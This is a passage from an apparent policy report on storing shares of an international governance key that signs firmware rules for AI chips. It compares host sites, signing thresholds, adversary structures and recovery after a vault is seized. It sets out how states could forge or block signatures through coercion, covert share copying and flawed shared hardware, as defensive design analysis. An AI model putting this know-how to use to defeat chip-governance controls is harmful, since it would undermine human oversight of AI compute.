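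But the chip's designer would probably still write the firmware. If its government forbade it to send new versions abroad, the custodian body would have nothing new to sign. Export law could also stop foreign experts from examining the code, even at the designer's offices. American rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export". Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary's letter lifting the June controls expressly mentioned deemed exports.

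The custodian body could keep the chips running without the maker's help by extending the version they already had. It could not change the rules or repair a security flaw until the maker's government relented, unless the treaty had given it a complete copy of the source code and it employed engineers who could work on the code.

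## What kinds of site are available?

A custodian body could keep a key share at its own headquarters, in a dedicated vault in a neutral state, in a data embassy, in a member state's diplomatic mission, or in a vault inside one of the rival powers. Small, stable hosts offer the best legal protection but could not hold off a strong army. Great powers could, but they are the most likely to interfere with a share themselves. A mix of sites seems better than relying on any one kind, as long as hosting a share doesn't bring a great power closer to meeting the signing rule on its own.

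A *data embassy* is a room of servers that one state keeps in another under an agreement that protects it much like an embassy. The ratings below are rough judgements because nobody has kept a governance key at any of these sites.

| Site | Legal protection | Exposure to force | Independence from alliances | Access for officers of all nationalities | Motive to interfere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
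| Headquarters | Strong, with a good agreement | High if the host is small | Depends on the host | Good, since staff and delegates visit constantly | Moderate, but the host has more to lose |
| Vault in a neutral state | Strong, with a good agreement | High | Good on paper | Good, unless neighbours close the routes | Fairly low |
| Data embassy | Strong for equipment and data, but weak for people | High if the host is small | Depends on the host | Needs extra clauses | Fairly low |
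| Diplomatic mission | Strong for the building, uncertain for a key | Moderate | Depends on two states | Poor | High for the state that owns the mission |
| Vault in a rival power | Weak in a serious dispute | Low from outsiders, very high from the host | None | Poor in a crisis | Very high |

### The headquarters

A headquarters would already have guards and visas for staff, and its host country would have more to lose from a raid than the host of a small vault would.

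The disadvantage of using headquarters is that a single police cordon could trap the director, the records and the share, along with the people who would normally investigate trouble at another site. The custodian body should keep at most one share there and make sure the other sites can sign without instructions from headquarters.

### Estonia's servers in Luxembourg

In 2007 a wave of cyberattacks knocked out Estonian banks, newspapers and government websites. Estonia later decided to keep copies of its most important records abroad (Nighat, *Data embassies*, 2026) and signed an agreement with Luxembourg on 20 June 2017. The servers are in a data centre in Betzdorf and hold the land, population and business registers, among others (ComplexDiscovery, *Digital embassies get a global rulebook in WEF and Bain white paper*, 2026).

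Estonia could have put the servers in its existing embassy, but it was unclear whether the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations would protect them. Laura Kask says in Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data* that Estonia "didn't want to be the first to go to court" to find out. Estonia and Luxembourg therefore agreed on new rules. *Projet de loi No 7185* (Chambre des Députés, 2017), the Luxembourg bill to approve the agreement, contains its full text and notes that the data centre is not legally an embassy.

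Luxembourg rents the room to Estonia, which owns the equipment. Luxembourg officials, including police and soldiers, may not enter without approval from Estonia's authorized representative. The agreement presumes this approval in a fire or another emergency that needs immediate protective measures, which is the same weakness as in the Dutch headquarters agreements.

The equipment is immune from every form of legal process. Under the agreement, everything Estonia stores there is also part of its archives, which are inviolable. If a custodian body's agreement used the same wording, its key shares would count as archives too, at least in that host state.

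People get no immunity. This may not matter much for servers that Estonian officials can manage from Tallinn, but officers who had to insert smart cards on site would be exposed to arrest and court orders. A custodian body would have to add immunity for these officers.

Either state can end the agreement with 24 months' notice. Luxembourg may then hand the equipment and data only to Estonia's authorized representative. If Luxembourg cannot identify one, it must protect them as it does its own archives until a legal representative of Estonia can take them. This clause would be useful in a repeat of 1940, when Estonia's Soviet rulers tried to collect the country's gold. A custodian body could adapt it in case someone captures its director or two people claim the post.

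A custodian body could probably get similar terms, even though it is not a state. When the Luxembourg government proposed the bill, it mentioned that international organizations already had data centres in the country. Renting from the host government under a treaty would also avoid most of the problems of a cage in a commercial data centre. However, the room in Betzdorf has to meet NATO's standards for physical security, which suits Estonia, a NATO member, but would hardly reassure Russia or China.

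### What newer data embassy laws add

Monaco opened a data embassy in Luxembourg in July 2021, according to the Luxembourg government's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*. India has explored an arrangement with the United Arab Emirates, and Singapore has looked at a site in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Bahrain and Saudi Arabia have tried to attract foreign data through legislation. Bahrain's 2018 law lets approved cloud providers host data in Bahrain under another country's law. Saudi Arabia published a draft Global AI Hub Law in April 2025, and it was still a draft when Nighat wrote in August 2026. It describes three arrangements:

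- In a *private hub*, a foreign government runs its own data centre in Saudi Arabia, and its laws govern the data.
- In an *extended hub*, a private operator runs the data centre, also under the foreign government's laws.
- In a *virtual hub*, a company hosts its customers' data under the law of a foreign state that Saudi Arabia has approved.

Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) explains that in private and extended hubs, the foreign government's laws apply on the terms of a bilateral agreement with Saudi Arabia. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, a virtual hub can apply only the law of a country where the customer is domiciled or incorporated. An organization created by treaty doesn't obviously have such a country, so a virtual hub would be a poor fit for a custodian body.

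The exceptions in the draft are a more serious problem. In a virtual hub, Saudi authorities could act if they reasonably considered that hosting the data might harm the kingdom or any other state. A host could easily make that claim about a key that can disable AI chips. For every type of hub, the Council of Ministers could end an agreement to protect "safety, national security, and sovereignty", according to Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies*. EnterpriseAM reports that the foreign government would then have 120 days to retrieve its data. Estonia's treaty gives it two years.

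The World Economic Forum and the consultancy Bain published voluntary guidance for such agreements in May 2026. It recommends that the parties log every request for access or disclosure and let an independent body, such as a joint commission, review the log. This would be worth copying at a key site because the host would find it harder to keep its requests secret, though a log would not stop a raid.

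People disagree about how much a data embassy achieves. The legal scholar Mando Rachovitsa argues that a state can use international law and technology to exercise sovereignty over its data outside its territory, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Rachovitsa on the Data Embassy Model* (2026). Nighat is more sceptical because the arrangement depends on the treaty, the host's stability and its technology suppliers. Dell EMC, Ericsson and Telia, for example, supported Estonia's cloud infrastructure.

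The wars of 2026 support Nighat's point about stability, because the governments offering to protect other countries' data had trouble protecting their own territory. In March, drone strikes hit Amazon's data centres in the Middle East, and airports and a stock market stopped working. That month the Saudi cabinet condemned Iranian attacks on Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states, according to Argaam's *Saudi Cabinet names 2026 ‘Year of AI’* (2026).

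### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

The closest precedent for a dedicated vault is a uranium warehouse in eastern Kazakhstan. The IAEA owns the uranium and would sell it to a member state whose normal supply of reactor fuel had broken down. The warehouse holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, according to the IAEA's *Fully stocked and operational*. This uranium can be made into fuel for an ordinary power reactor but not into a bomb.

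The IAEA invited states to offer a site for its low-enriched uranium (LEU) bank in 2011 and signed an agreement with Kazakhstan in August 2015. The agreement, published in the IAEA's *INFCIRC/916* (2017), leaves the uranium in the agency's legal possession and makes it immune from search, requisition, confiscation and any other interference. Otherwise, Kazakh law applies at the site. A local company, the Ulba Metallurgical Plant, owns and manages the 880-square-metre warehouse, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA and Russia agree on transit for LEU Bank*.

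A key site could partly copy how the agreement divides control. The IAEA can fit its own locks and seals, and can install monitoring equipment to check that the uranium is safe from theft, sabotage and "seizure by force". Its staff can enter at any time, although Kazakhstan may escort them, and can request multiple-entry visas valid for at least a year. Kazakhstan must also supply electricity and unobstructed satellite links, with the same priority in a failure that the Netherlands promises the OPCW.

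But Kazakhstan can enter without consent to carry out safety inspections or respond to an actual or threatened emergency. The plant's employees can also enter to do their work. The plant must record each entry and report it to the IAEA. These rules are reasonable for uranium, because an inspector cannot copy what is inside a steel cylinder by touching it. At a key site, the host's inspectors should be able to check the wiring and fire exits but never come near the module.

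The IAEA pays one euro a year for storage, and Kazakhstan covers the electricity, heating and local staff. If Kazakhstan broke the agreement and the IAEA had to move the bank abroad, Kazakhstan would pay for the move. The first ten-year term ends on 31 January 2027, and the agreement then renews automatically unless one side gave at least a year's notice.

Kazakhstan is landlocked, so the IAEA also needed its neighbours' cooperation. The IAEA signed a transit agreement with Russia in 2015 and later a similar one with China, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Both cover shipments to and from the bank, so the uranium could still be moved through one country if a dispute closed the route through the other.

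A security module is much easier to move than 90 tonnes of uranium, but its operators would still need to get in and out of the host country. A custodian body could ask the host's neighbours to promise to let officers and sealed equipment through, and not to interfere with the site's data cables. For a landlocked host, these promises might matter almost as much as the host's own.

The fuel bank seems to have worked so far. In January 2022 a mainly Russian force entered Kazakhstan at its president's request to help put down unrest, and it left within weeks with no known effect on the bank. The head of the IAEA toured the bank in April 2023, according to World Nuclear News' *Kazakhstan and IAEA agreement to strengthen nuclear cooperation* (2023).

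This is only modest evidence that a key share would be safe there. Kazakhstan mines more uranium than any other country and would gain almost nothing by seizing the agency's stock, and Russia has plenty of its own. Both might behave differently if the warehouse held part of a key to their AI chips.

### Seeds in the Arctic

Norway built the Svalbard Global Seed Vault inside a mountain on an Arctic archipelago, as a backup for the world's *gene banks*, which store seeds to preserve crop varieties. Norway owns the building and charges nothing for storage. Each gene bank still owns its seeds, and the vault's staff do not open the seed boxes, according to the Svalbard Global Seed Vault's *Purpose, operations and organisation*.

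The Norwegian Ministry of Agriculture and Food's *Deposit Agreement* (2021) gives depositors little protection. It is governed entirely by Norwegian law and creates no rights under international law. A depositor can ask for its seeds back at any time, but Norway has a year to return them. Norway can also end a deposit with a year's notice if its policy on the seed vault changes. If its staff damage the seeds through negligence, it owes only the cost of packing and shipping new samples. Disputes go to arbitration, but only a Norwegian court can enforce an award against the ministry.

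Gene banks accept these terms because they risk little. The contract normally requires them to have another duplicate of the seeds elsewhere, so they would lose only a spare copy if Norway broke its promises. The vault proved useful in 2015, when a research centre that had lost access to its gene bank near Aleppo, in Syria, withdrew seeds to rebuild its collection.

Svalbard's terms might be good enough for an encrypted backup, provided that the decryption key was in another country. A working key share needs stronger terms, because a host that copied it would gain something even if the custodian body had a spare. An unusual advantage for officers is that people of any nationality can stay in Svalbard without a visa. However, most of them would fly through mainland Norway, which may require a visa, and Norway belongs to NATO.

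### A share in an embassy

A member state could offer to keep a share in one of its embassies. This would be quick to arrange, because the Vienna Convention already protects embassies and their staff in almost every country. The building would have guards and secure communications from the first day.

However, the Convention protects the work of a diplomatic mission, and a host could argue that signing rules for AI chips is not part of that work. The host can also expel any diplomat without giving a reason and refuse to accept diplomats who are citizens of a third country. If it refused them, officers from other member states would have to come as ordinary visitors, and the host could deny them visas.

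An embassy also exposes the share to two governments. The state that owns the embassy controls the building and could secretly extract the share. The host could surround the embassy or cut off its power. Raids are rare, but in April 2024 Ecuadorian police broke into the Mexican embassy in Quito to arrest a former vice-president. Hosts have long spied on embassies, and a module in one would be an attractive target.

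An embassy would make more sense for a state that held its own complete key, as in the approver scheme, because the state could keep a spare there in case an invader captured its capital. A vault under the custodian body's own control would be better for a share that is supposed to belong to everyone.

### How neutral are neutral hosts?

A small neutral state has some advantages as a host. It is usually stable and has courts that can rule against the government. It probably has no large AI industry to protect. Rival powers may also accept a site there when neither would accept one in the other's territory. The fuel bank supports this, since Russia and China both agreed to let the uranium cross their territory, and the United States helped to pay for it.

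Neutrality has often failed to protect small states. Prussia signed the 1867 treaty that made Luxembourg neutral, but Germany invaded Luxembourg in 1914 and again in 1940. Neutral states can also change their policy while a vault is still in use. Luxembourg became a founding member of NATO in 1949. Sweden stayed out of military alliances for about two centuries, then applied to join NATO in 2022 and became a member in 2024.

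A larger country can put pressure on a neutral one without sending soldiers. Swiss law had protected bank customers' secrecy since 1934, but in 2009 Switzerland agreed to give the United States information on about 4,450 UBS accounts, under threat of American legal action against the bank. A Swiss court ruled in January 2010 that the agreement lacked a sufficient legal basis, but parliament approved it in June. The United States got most of what it wanted even though Switzerland's institutions worked as they should. A custodian body should expect similar pressure on any host whose banks or exporters depend on a great power.

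A site's location can also undermine its neutrality. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the European Union closed its airspace to Russian aircraft, and Russia's foreign minister cancelled a trip to the UN in Geneva. A Russian key officer would have had trouble reaching a vault there that week, even if the headquarters agreement guaranteed access. Switzerland also adopted the EU's sanctions, and Russia said it no longer considered the country neutral.

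Neutral suppliers deserve the same caution, since the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines. Neutral hosts are still among the better options, but the custodian body should choose them based on which larger countries each one depends on. Switzerland depends heavily on the EU and the United States, and Kazakhstan on Russia and China. Placing one key share in each would be safer than placing two in Switzerland, because the same government would find it hard to put pressure on both countries.

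### Shares in rival capitals

The custodian body could also put one key share in Washington and another in Beijing. Outsiders are unlikely to storm a vault in either city, although both cities would be targets in a major war. Each government could block the use of the share on its territory, but neither could sign alone. Knowing that its rival faced the same limit might persuade a government to join.

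This argument depends heavily on the signing rule. If any three of five shares can sign, putting shares in rival capitals makes forgery easier for the rivals. If all five shares are in small states, the United States has to obtain three of them to forge a signature. If one is in Washington, one is in Beijing and three are in small states, the United States could take the first from its own territory and would need only two from the small states. China would have the same advantage.

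A stricter rule would solve that problem by requiring the Washington share, the Beijing share and any two of the other three for every signature. Neither rival could then forge a signature without the other's share, even if it controlled all three small hosts. But each could veto any signature. If the chips stopped without a renewal, either government could shut them all down by blocking access to the share in its capital. As in the approver scheme, extending the existing rules could require fewer parties. A separate key that did not need both rivals' shares could sign those extensions.

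Legal protection would protect a key share less in a rival capital than in Geneva, because both rival governments have intelligence agencies that might extract the share from its module. It would be safest to assume that each government can use the share on its own soil whenever it likes.

Reciprocity would help to some extent. If the United States kept Chinese officers out of the Washington vault, China could keep American officers out of the one in Beijing. Fear of retaliation is a large part of why states respect each other's embassies. But retaliation would also put a second share out of use. Since any three of the five shares are enough to sign, the three small states could still do so, but only if all three shares were available.

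Russia has hosted something similar. In March 2010 it agreed with the IAEA to keep a reserve of 120 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at Angarsk, in Siberia, at its own expense, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The Moscow Times' *Rosatom, IAEA Open Nuclear Bank* reports that the uranium was to be stored under the agency's seal. As with the recordings in Iran, the IAEA could not use a seal to force the host to hand over what it held. The IAEA later set up its own bank in Kazakhstan, so a country that needs fuel now has two possible sources. Key shares could similarly be split between great powers and smaller hosts.

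### Siting in plans for a multinational AI project

Some researchers want countries to develop advanced AI together, and such a project would have to choose sites for its data centres. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with substantial AI talent and resources that cannot individually keep up with the United States and China. It discusses siting briefly and doesn't name a host country or mention governance keys.

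One proposal is for a "semi-distributed structure, with a few core facilities". There would be fewer core facilities than member states, so that enough researchers could work together at each one. That reason doesn't apply to key vaults, which need few staff and are safer far apart.

They want the partnership to rely as little as possible on computing power that is in non-member states or foreign-owned, because a foreign provider could cut off access, steal data or tamper with the models. By the same reasoning, a custodian body should prefer hosts that have joined the chip agreement. A member would have accepted the rules and would lose something if the system failed, but any chips it owned would give it more reason to interfere.

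Abecassis and colleagues add that their view of foreign data centres could change if better hardware security made it much harder to exploit physical access. Better hardware security modules would also make it safer to keep a key share in a country that the other members did not fully trust, but they would not prevent that country from shutting the other members out of the site.

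## Does spreading shares across countries protect against coercion?

Spreading key shares across countries protects well against a single coercive host. It protects much less against an alliance, a shared supplier or a patient intelligence service, because each of these can reach several sites. The remaining protection depends on the signing rule and on which sites could be compromised together.

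### How many sites an attacker needs

If each of *n* sites holds one share and signing takes *t* shares, an attacker needs the shares from *t* sites to forge a signature. Blocking a signature takes *n* − *t* + 1 sites, because the remaining sites then have fewer than *t* shares. The two numbers add up to *n* + 1, so raising the threshold by one without adding sites means an attacker needs one more site to forge a signature but one fewer to block one, and making both harder requires more sites.

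ICANN keeps two complete copies of the root key, which amounts to a threshold of one out of two, so an attacker needs control of only one copy to forge a signature. Requiring all approvers to agree makes blocking easiest, since coercing any one of them into refusing is enough.

To block new rules on its own, a state needs *n* − *k* + 1 of the *n* votes, where *k* is the number required to pass them. Aarne and Petrie give the number as *n* − *k*, which is one too few. If passing a rule takes five votes out of seven, a state that withholds two still leaves the five needed to pass it, so the state must control three votes to block it.

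Blocking a signature also takes less coordination than forging one. A forger has to bring together the shares, or the partial signatures made with them. But a war at one site, a power cut at another and a visa dispute at a third could together make a five-of-seven key unusable without anyone planning it.

### Signing without assembling the key

The simplest way to use a divided key is for the holders to bring their shares to one computer, which rebuilds the key and signs. The whole key is then in one building under one government, if only for a minute, and anyone who copies it there never needs the shares again. Joint signing avoids this, as a toy example with a threshold of two shows.

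A key can be split using a straight line on a graph. The key is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis, and each share is the height of the line at some other point. If the key is 7 and the line rises by 4 at each step, site 1 gets 11, site 2 gets 15 and site 3 gets 19. One share reveals nothing about the key, because lines of every slope pass through that point. Two shares are enough to determine the line. Sites 1 and 2, for instance, can find the key by doubling the first share and subtracting the second: 22 − 15 = 7. To require more than two shares, the line is replaced with a curve that takes more points to determine.

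Now suppose that signing a file means multiplying the key by a number *m* calculated from the file. Site 1 sends out 11*m* and site 2 sends out 15*m*. Anyone can double the first and subtract the second to get 7*m*, which is exactly the signature that the complete key would have produced. Nobody has had to calculate 7. (In the toy version, an eavesdropper could divide by *m* to find the key. Real schemes use enormous numbers, and an operation that nobody knows how to reverse.)

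*Thetacrypt* (2025), a paper on software for joint signing and similar tasks, describes two ways to create the key. A trusted dealer can generate it and hand out the shares, or the parties can generate it together.

Using a dealer would be a serious mistake for a governance key, because the dealer's host could copy the whole key before the other sites opened. In joint generation, each site draws its own random line, sends a different point on it to every other site, and keeps one point for itself. Each site then adds the point it kept to the points it received. The totals are shares of a key that no site has held in full.

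The technology is still developing. NIST issued the final version of its call for such schemes in January 2026 (Brandão and Peralta, *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, 2026) and scheduled 24 preview talks for that September and October. The call is meant to build reference material, so it doesn't yet give laboratories a standard for certifying a module that signs jointly.

According to PQShield's *We are speaking at MPTS 2026*, one candidate is a joint version of ML-DSA, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. That resistance matters because a chip's factory-set public key may have to last as long as the chip.

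If no suitable modules were available, the custodian body could use separate keys instead, as in the approver scheme, and the arithmetic would be the same.

### An example with seven sites

Suppose a custodian body has key shares in seven countries, and each site has a 5% chance of capture over ten years. Capture means the attacker can both use the share and withhold it. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has the data to estimate real ones.

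With seven sites and a threshold of five, an attacker must capture five sites to forge and three to block. At a threshold of four, both take four. If each site has a 5% chance of being captured, independently of the others, the chance that exactly three are captured is 35 × 0.05³ × 0.95⁴, or about 0.36%, where 35 is the number of ways to choose three sites from seven. Adding the chances of four or more captures gives a chance of about 0.4% that an attacker can block at a threshold of five. The chance that an attacker captures the five or more sites needed to forge at that threshold is about 6 in a million.

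Now add a 2% chance that one alliance takes three particular sites together:

| | Forging, 5 of 7 | Blocking, 5 of 7 | Forging or blocking, 4 of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent captures only | 0.0006% | 0.4% | 0.02% |
| With a 2% chance of a joint capture | 0.03% | 2.4% | 0.4% |

The alliance now accounts for most of the risk of blocking. If better guards and equipment halved each site's own risk, from 5% to 2.5%, the chance of blocking at a threshold of five would fall only from 2.4% to about 2%. Moving one of the alliance's three sites to a country outside it would cut the chance to about 0.8%, even without those improvements. The alliance also makes forging almost 50 times as likely at that threshold, though still unlikely, because an attacker who has its three shares needs only two of the other four.

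Using the same 5% for forging and blocking also favors the higher threshold, since a share is usually easier to block than to extract. If each site independently had a 10% chance of being blocked and a 1% chance of giving up its share, a threshold of five would give a 2.6% chance of blocking and about a 2 in a billion chance of forging. A threshold of four would give about a 0.3% chance of blocking and a 1 in 3 million chance of forging. On those numbers, four looks better unless forging would be vastly more harmful than blocking.

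As in the approver scheme, extending the existing rules could require fewer signatures than changing them. If an extension needed only three of seven shares of a separate key, an alliance would have to control five sites to block it, but an alliance that controlled three could extend the old rules by itself.

### Counting blocs instead of flags

*Realistic versus Rational Secret Sharing* (2019) describes threshold signatures as preventing fraud by insiders who would otherwise sign in their organization's name. Spreading shares across countries may protect less well against governments than against a dishonest employee acting alone, because a government could work with its allies to coerce shareholders in several countries.

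Computer scientists have met the same problem with ordinary failures. Cryptobern's *Consensus Beyond Thresholds* calls the usual assumption "safety by numbers" and notes that it holds only if the parts of a system fail independently. It quotes Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, who called that assumption "absolutely unrealistic". Alpos and Cachin (2022) object that current systems express their assumptions only as numbers of parties, as if all parties were alike.

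Martin Hirt and Ueli Maurer had already worked out a more general approach in *Player simulation and general adversary structures in perfect multiparty computation* (2000). The designer starts with an *adversary structure*, a list of every set of parties that one adversary might control together. If a set is on the list, all its subsets are too, because an adversary who can control three sites can also control any two of them.

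Hirt and Maurer proved that, against adversaries who only spy, the parties can compute together with perfect security if and only if no two of the listed sets of parties an adversary might control cover everybody. If adversaries can also make parties misbehave, perfect security requires that no three sets cover everybody. But Hirt and Tschudi (2013) report in *Efficient General-Adversary Multi-Party Computation* that the two-set condition is enough for systems that rely on cryptographic assumptions, as digital signatures already do.

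The two-set condition matters for a governance key because two alliances could together control all the sites. For example, alliance A might host three of the seven sites and be able to pressure a fourth host, while alliance B hosts two and can pressure the remaining one. If A's group refuses to sign, only B's group is left. If B's group can sign alone, B can forge signatures, and if it can't, A can block them. No threshold or other signing rule can prevent both.

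Moving one of A's three sites to a country that neither alliance could pressure would fix this. Each group would then have three sites, and the remaining one would belong to neither. With a threshold of four, neither group could forge or block.

Hirt and Tschudi recommend this approach particularly for small groups. The list grows very quickly, and they expect about a million sets for 25 parties. Seven sites have only 128 possible combinations, few enough for diplomats to go through by hand.

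The signing rule can also refer to blocs. *Span Programs and General Secure Multi-Party Computation* notes that secret sharing can follow arbitrary rules about who must take part, not just a count. In the original example, the custodian body could treat alliance A, alliance B and each of the two other hosts as a bloc, and require signatures from any three of the four. A's share would be divided again among its three sites. Alliance A could then no longer block signing by itself, which it could do under the five-of-seven rule. But if it could pressure another bloc into refusing, the two together could still block signing. A's members might also object that three of them together had only as much say as one small neutral country.

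Dividing one government's votes among several independent representatives doesn't help either. Aarne and Petrie mention this option, but expect that the government would have an incentive to make the representatives vote together.

The main difficulty is agreeing on which combinations of countries to list. The United States and China would each worry about different combinations, and the rule would have to cover both countries' lists. Some ties between countries are secret, as those of Swiss intelligence were in the Crypto AG case. Other ties change, as when Sweden joined NATO, so the custodian body would have to review the list regularly and move shares when the list changed.

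### Two departments, one president

The key split planned for the American Clipper chip looked safer than it was. The Clinton administration announced the chip in April 1993 as a way to encrypt telephone calls while still letting law enforcement agencies listen in with legal authority. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), each chip had its own secret key, which the government would divide into two components. One "escrow agent" in the Commerce Department would keep the first, and another in the Treasury would keep the second.

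This two-of-two threshold protected users against a thief or a corrupt official in either department, because one component alone revealed nothing about the key. But both departments were in the executive branch and answered to the same president. The agents had to release their components once an official certified that a wiretap was lawful, and they had no duty to check that it was. The Attorney General set the procedures, and a president could have told her to change them, even secretly.

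The split did not protect users whose main worry was the American government. That was consistent with its official purpose, since the government was supposed to have access with proper authority. Decrypting a call also required investigators to combine the two components, which gave them the chip's whole key. The first decoding device relied on investigators to delete that key by hand when the warrant expired.

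Later plans show how hard it was to avoid relying on one government. NIST told the Senate that the administration was considering escrow agents outside the Cabinet departments. In November 1995 the administration published draft criteria for exporting software with a similar escrow feature. According to the National Research Council, foreign governments could certify escrow agents only if they had formal agreements with the United States that were consistent with its law enforcement and national security requirements. The scheme might then have had agents in several countries, but all under governments that had agreed to cooperate with Washington.

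The manufacturing wasn't split at all. One company, Mykotronx, programmed every Clipper chip, so an attacker inside it might not have needed either department.

### Court orders and alliance pressure

Splitting a key across countries protects best against a court order in one host country. Under a five-of-seven rule, the order can produce at most one share, which leaves the host four shares short of what it needs to forge a signature and two short of what it needs to block one. If Lavabit's key had been divided this way, the American court's fines against its owner could have obtained only one share, which is useless on its own.

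Spreading shares across countries protects against coercion by a court only if the court can't reach the other sites through headquarters. If officers in all seven countries must obey the director, an order to the director is in effect an order to everyone. Each site should therefore check for itself that a request has followed the agreed procedure, and its officers should have the right to refuse an instruction from headquarters that hasn't followed it.

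A high threshold may not protect against coercion by an alliance, which can legally gain access to several sites at once. Its members may also share an interest in the result. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that the United States and its allies carry out the largest AI training runs in a joint project. If four of the seven hosts belonged to such a project, they would all gain from a rule that favoured it.

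The custodian body probably needs one list of countries that a great power could force to help with a forgery, and another of countries where it could block the body's work. The American sanctions on the International Criminal Court suggest that the second list would be much longer.

### Meetings of key officers

Officers may have to travel for training, and a badly designed scheme would also bring them together for every signing. The country hosting a meeting could detain officers from all seven sites without entering any of the vaults.

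Joint signing makes such a ceremony unnecessary, because officers can stay at their own sites and send only partial signatures. For other meetings, each site in the earlier example can send two of its seven cardholders, since its module needs three to activate. Even if the host detained all fourteen travellers, no site's two could activate its module, and every site would still have five cardholders at home. As a further precaution, travellers should leave their cards behind.

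The limit has to apply to people as well as sites. If the same officer holds cards for three sites, perhaps because qualified staff are scarce, detaining that officer weakens all three.

### Shared suppliers

Seven vaults in seven countries have the same weaknesses if they all use the same model of hardware security module. A secret flaw in that model could expose every share, and faulty firmware could disable every site on the same day.

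The threshold determines how many makers the custodian body needs. If a signature requires five of the seven shares, any three failures block it, so no maker should supply more than two sites and the body needs at least four makers. If it requires four of seven, three makers would be enough. The body also needs to group makers by bloc, since companies in the United States, France and Germany are all in NATO countries.

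Different brands of module can still share a weakness. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence agency, deliberately weakened two US encryption standards. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, was a method for generating random numbers. If four makers all followed a flawed standard, all of their modules would be flawed. The sites could reduce this risk by using random number generators based on different designs, as long as the final signatures remained compatible.

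Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each build a guarantee processor for AI chips to the same specification. Everything would pass through both processors, and the device would lock down if their outputs didn't match. Neither bloc could then exploit a backdoor in its own processor without the other noticing. Aarne and Petrie think the extra cost might be tolerable, for example if security rose from 5% to 10% of the cost of the AI chip.

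A key site could also require two modules from different makers to sign together, which is a two-out-of-two threshold. A hidden flaw in one module would then be less useful for forging signatures, but either maker could block signing. If the custodian body worries more about being unable to sign than about forgery, buying different modules for different sites seems better.

### Covert collection over years

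The seven-site example covers only ten years, but a government could collect shares for much longer, because copies don't expire by themselves. Forging, unlike blocking, doesn't require the failures to overlap in time. An intelligence service could bribe an officer at one site, copy a share during a repair at another six years later, and keep both copies until it had enough.

Suppose one service has a 2% chance each year of secretly copying the share at any one site. After 20 years, the chance that it has copied a particular share is about 33%, and the chance that it has copied at least five of the seven is about 4.5%. The threshold alone is therefore weak protection against a patient attacker, even if each site looks secure in any single year.

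Replacing all the shares every year, so that old copies stopped working, would cut that chance to about 1 in a million over the same 20 years, because the service would have to copy five shares within a single year. These figures are again based on the sites being independent, but one flaw in a common module could let the service copy five shares at once.

### Do more sites mean more places to breach?

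Each extra site raises the chance that attackers will breach at least one, which is a common objection to spreading shares. With seven sites and a 5% risk at each, the chance of at least one breach is about 30%, compared with 5% for a single vault. A custodian body with seven sites should expect some embarrassing incidents, and it would have to explain to governments why losing one share was not an emergency.

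Whether adding sites protects the key itself depends on whether the threshold also rises. If the threshold stays at three while the number of sites grows from five to nine, the chance of forging rises from about 0.1% to 0.8%, because the attacker needs the same number of shares and has more places to find them. If the threshold rises too, the chances of forging and blocking can both fall. Going from four of seven to five of nine reduces each from about 190 in a million to 33 in a million.

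If a simple majority of sites can sign and each site is more likely than not to be captured, adding sites increases the attacker's chance of capturing a majority. This might be the case in a general war.

In peacetime, shortages of money and staff are a more likely problem. Seven vaults need seven sets of guards, officers and agreements, and a small organization might run all of them badly. Suppose one excellent vault has a 5% risk of capture, and spreading the same budget over seven makes each one riskier. If the threshold is five and failures are independent, the divided key would be as likely to be blocked as the single vault once each site's risk reached about 13%. Forging would still be much less likely, at about 0.06%. A custodian body that mainly feared blocking would then do better to lower the threshold to four, or to open fewer sites and guard them properly.

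## What can be done after a site is seized or cut off?

Suppose the custodian body has key shares at seven sites, any five of which can sign, and police seize one. The other six can still sign, so no chip stops working. The body has to notice the seizure, make the captured share useless and open a replacement site before it loses two more. If it loses three sites, or if someone collects five shares, it has to replace the key inside the chips, which is much harder than replacing a site.

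### The first hours

The other sites should treat a module that stops responding as an alarm. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), from the same series as Aarne and Petrie's report, suggests that AI chips could frequently send an "all OK" signal, and that someone should investigate any chip that misses one. Modules in a vault could do the same. Each time, the other sites would send a new random number, and the module would sign it with a key separate from the governance key. Because the number changes, a captor couldn't record an old signal and replay it.

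This proves that the module is running but doesn't show who is in the room, and a careful captor would leave the module plugged in. The body therefore also needs door alarms, cameras that send footage abroad, and regular calls to officers who have agreed on a code word for duress.

Covert copying triggers none of these alarms. The first sign may be a signature that nobody at the custodian body remembers authorizing. The serial numbers that Aarne and Petrie suggest for updates would help, because if two different updates carry the same number, at least one is improper. But somebody has to see both updates, and a state that forged one for its own data centres would keep it secret. The chips could instead accept only updates that come with proof of an entry in a public log. A forger would then have to publish the forgery or take over the log too. However, the log's operators could block an update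 by refusing to record it.

Proving that no forgery exists is harder. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, it would probably take hardware-backed evidence from every device that contains the private key. With the key divided among seven modules, evidence from any three that they took no part is enough, because a signature takes five shares and the other four modules could not have produced one alone. This assumes that nobody has copied the shares in those three modules.

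### Making the captured share useless

The remaining sites can replace their shares with new shares of the same key. Amir Herzberg and colleagues described this method, called *proactive secret sharing*, in 1995 as a routine precaution against the gradual theft of shares.

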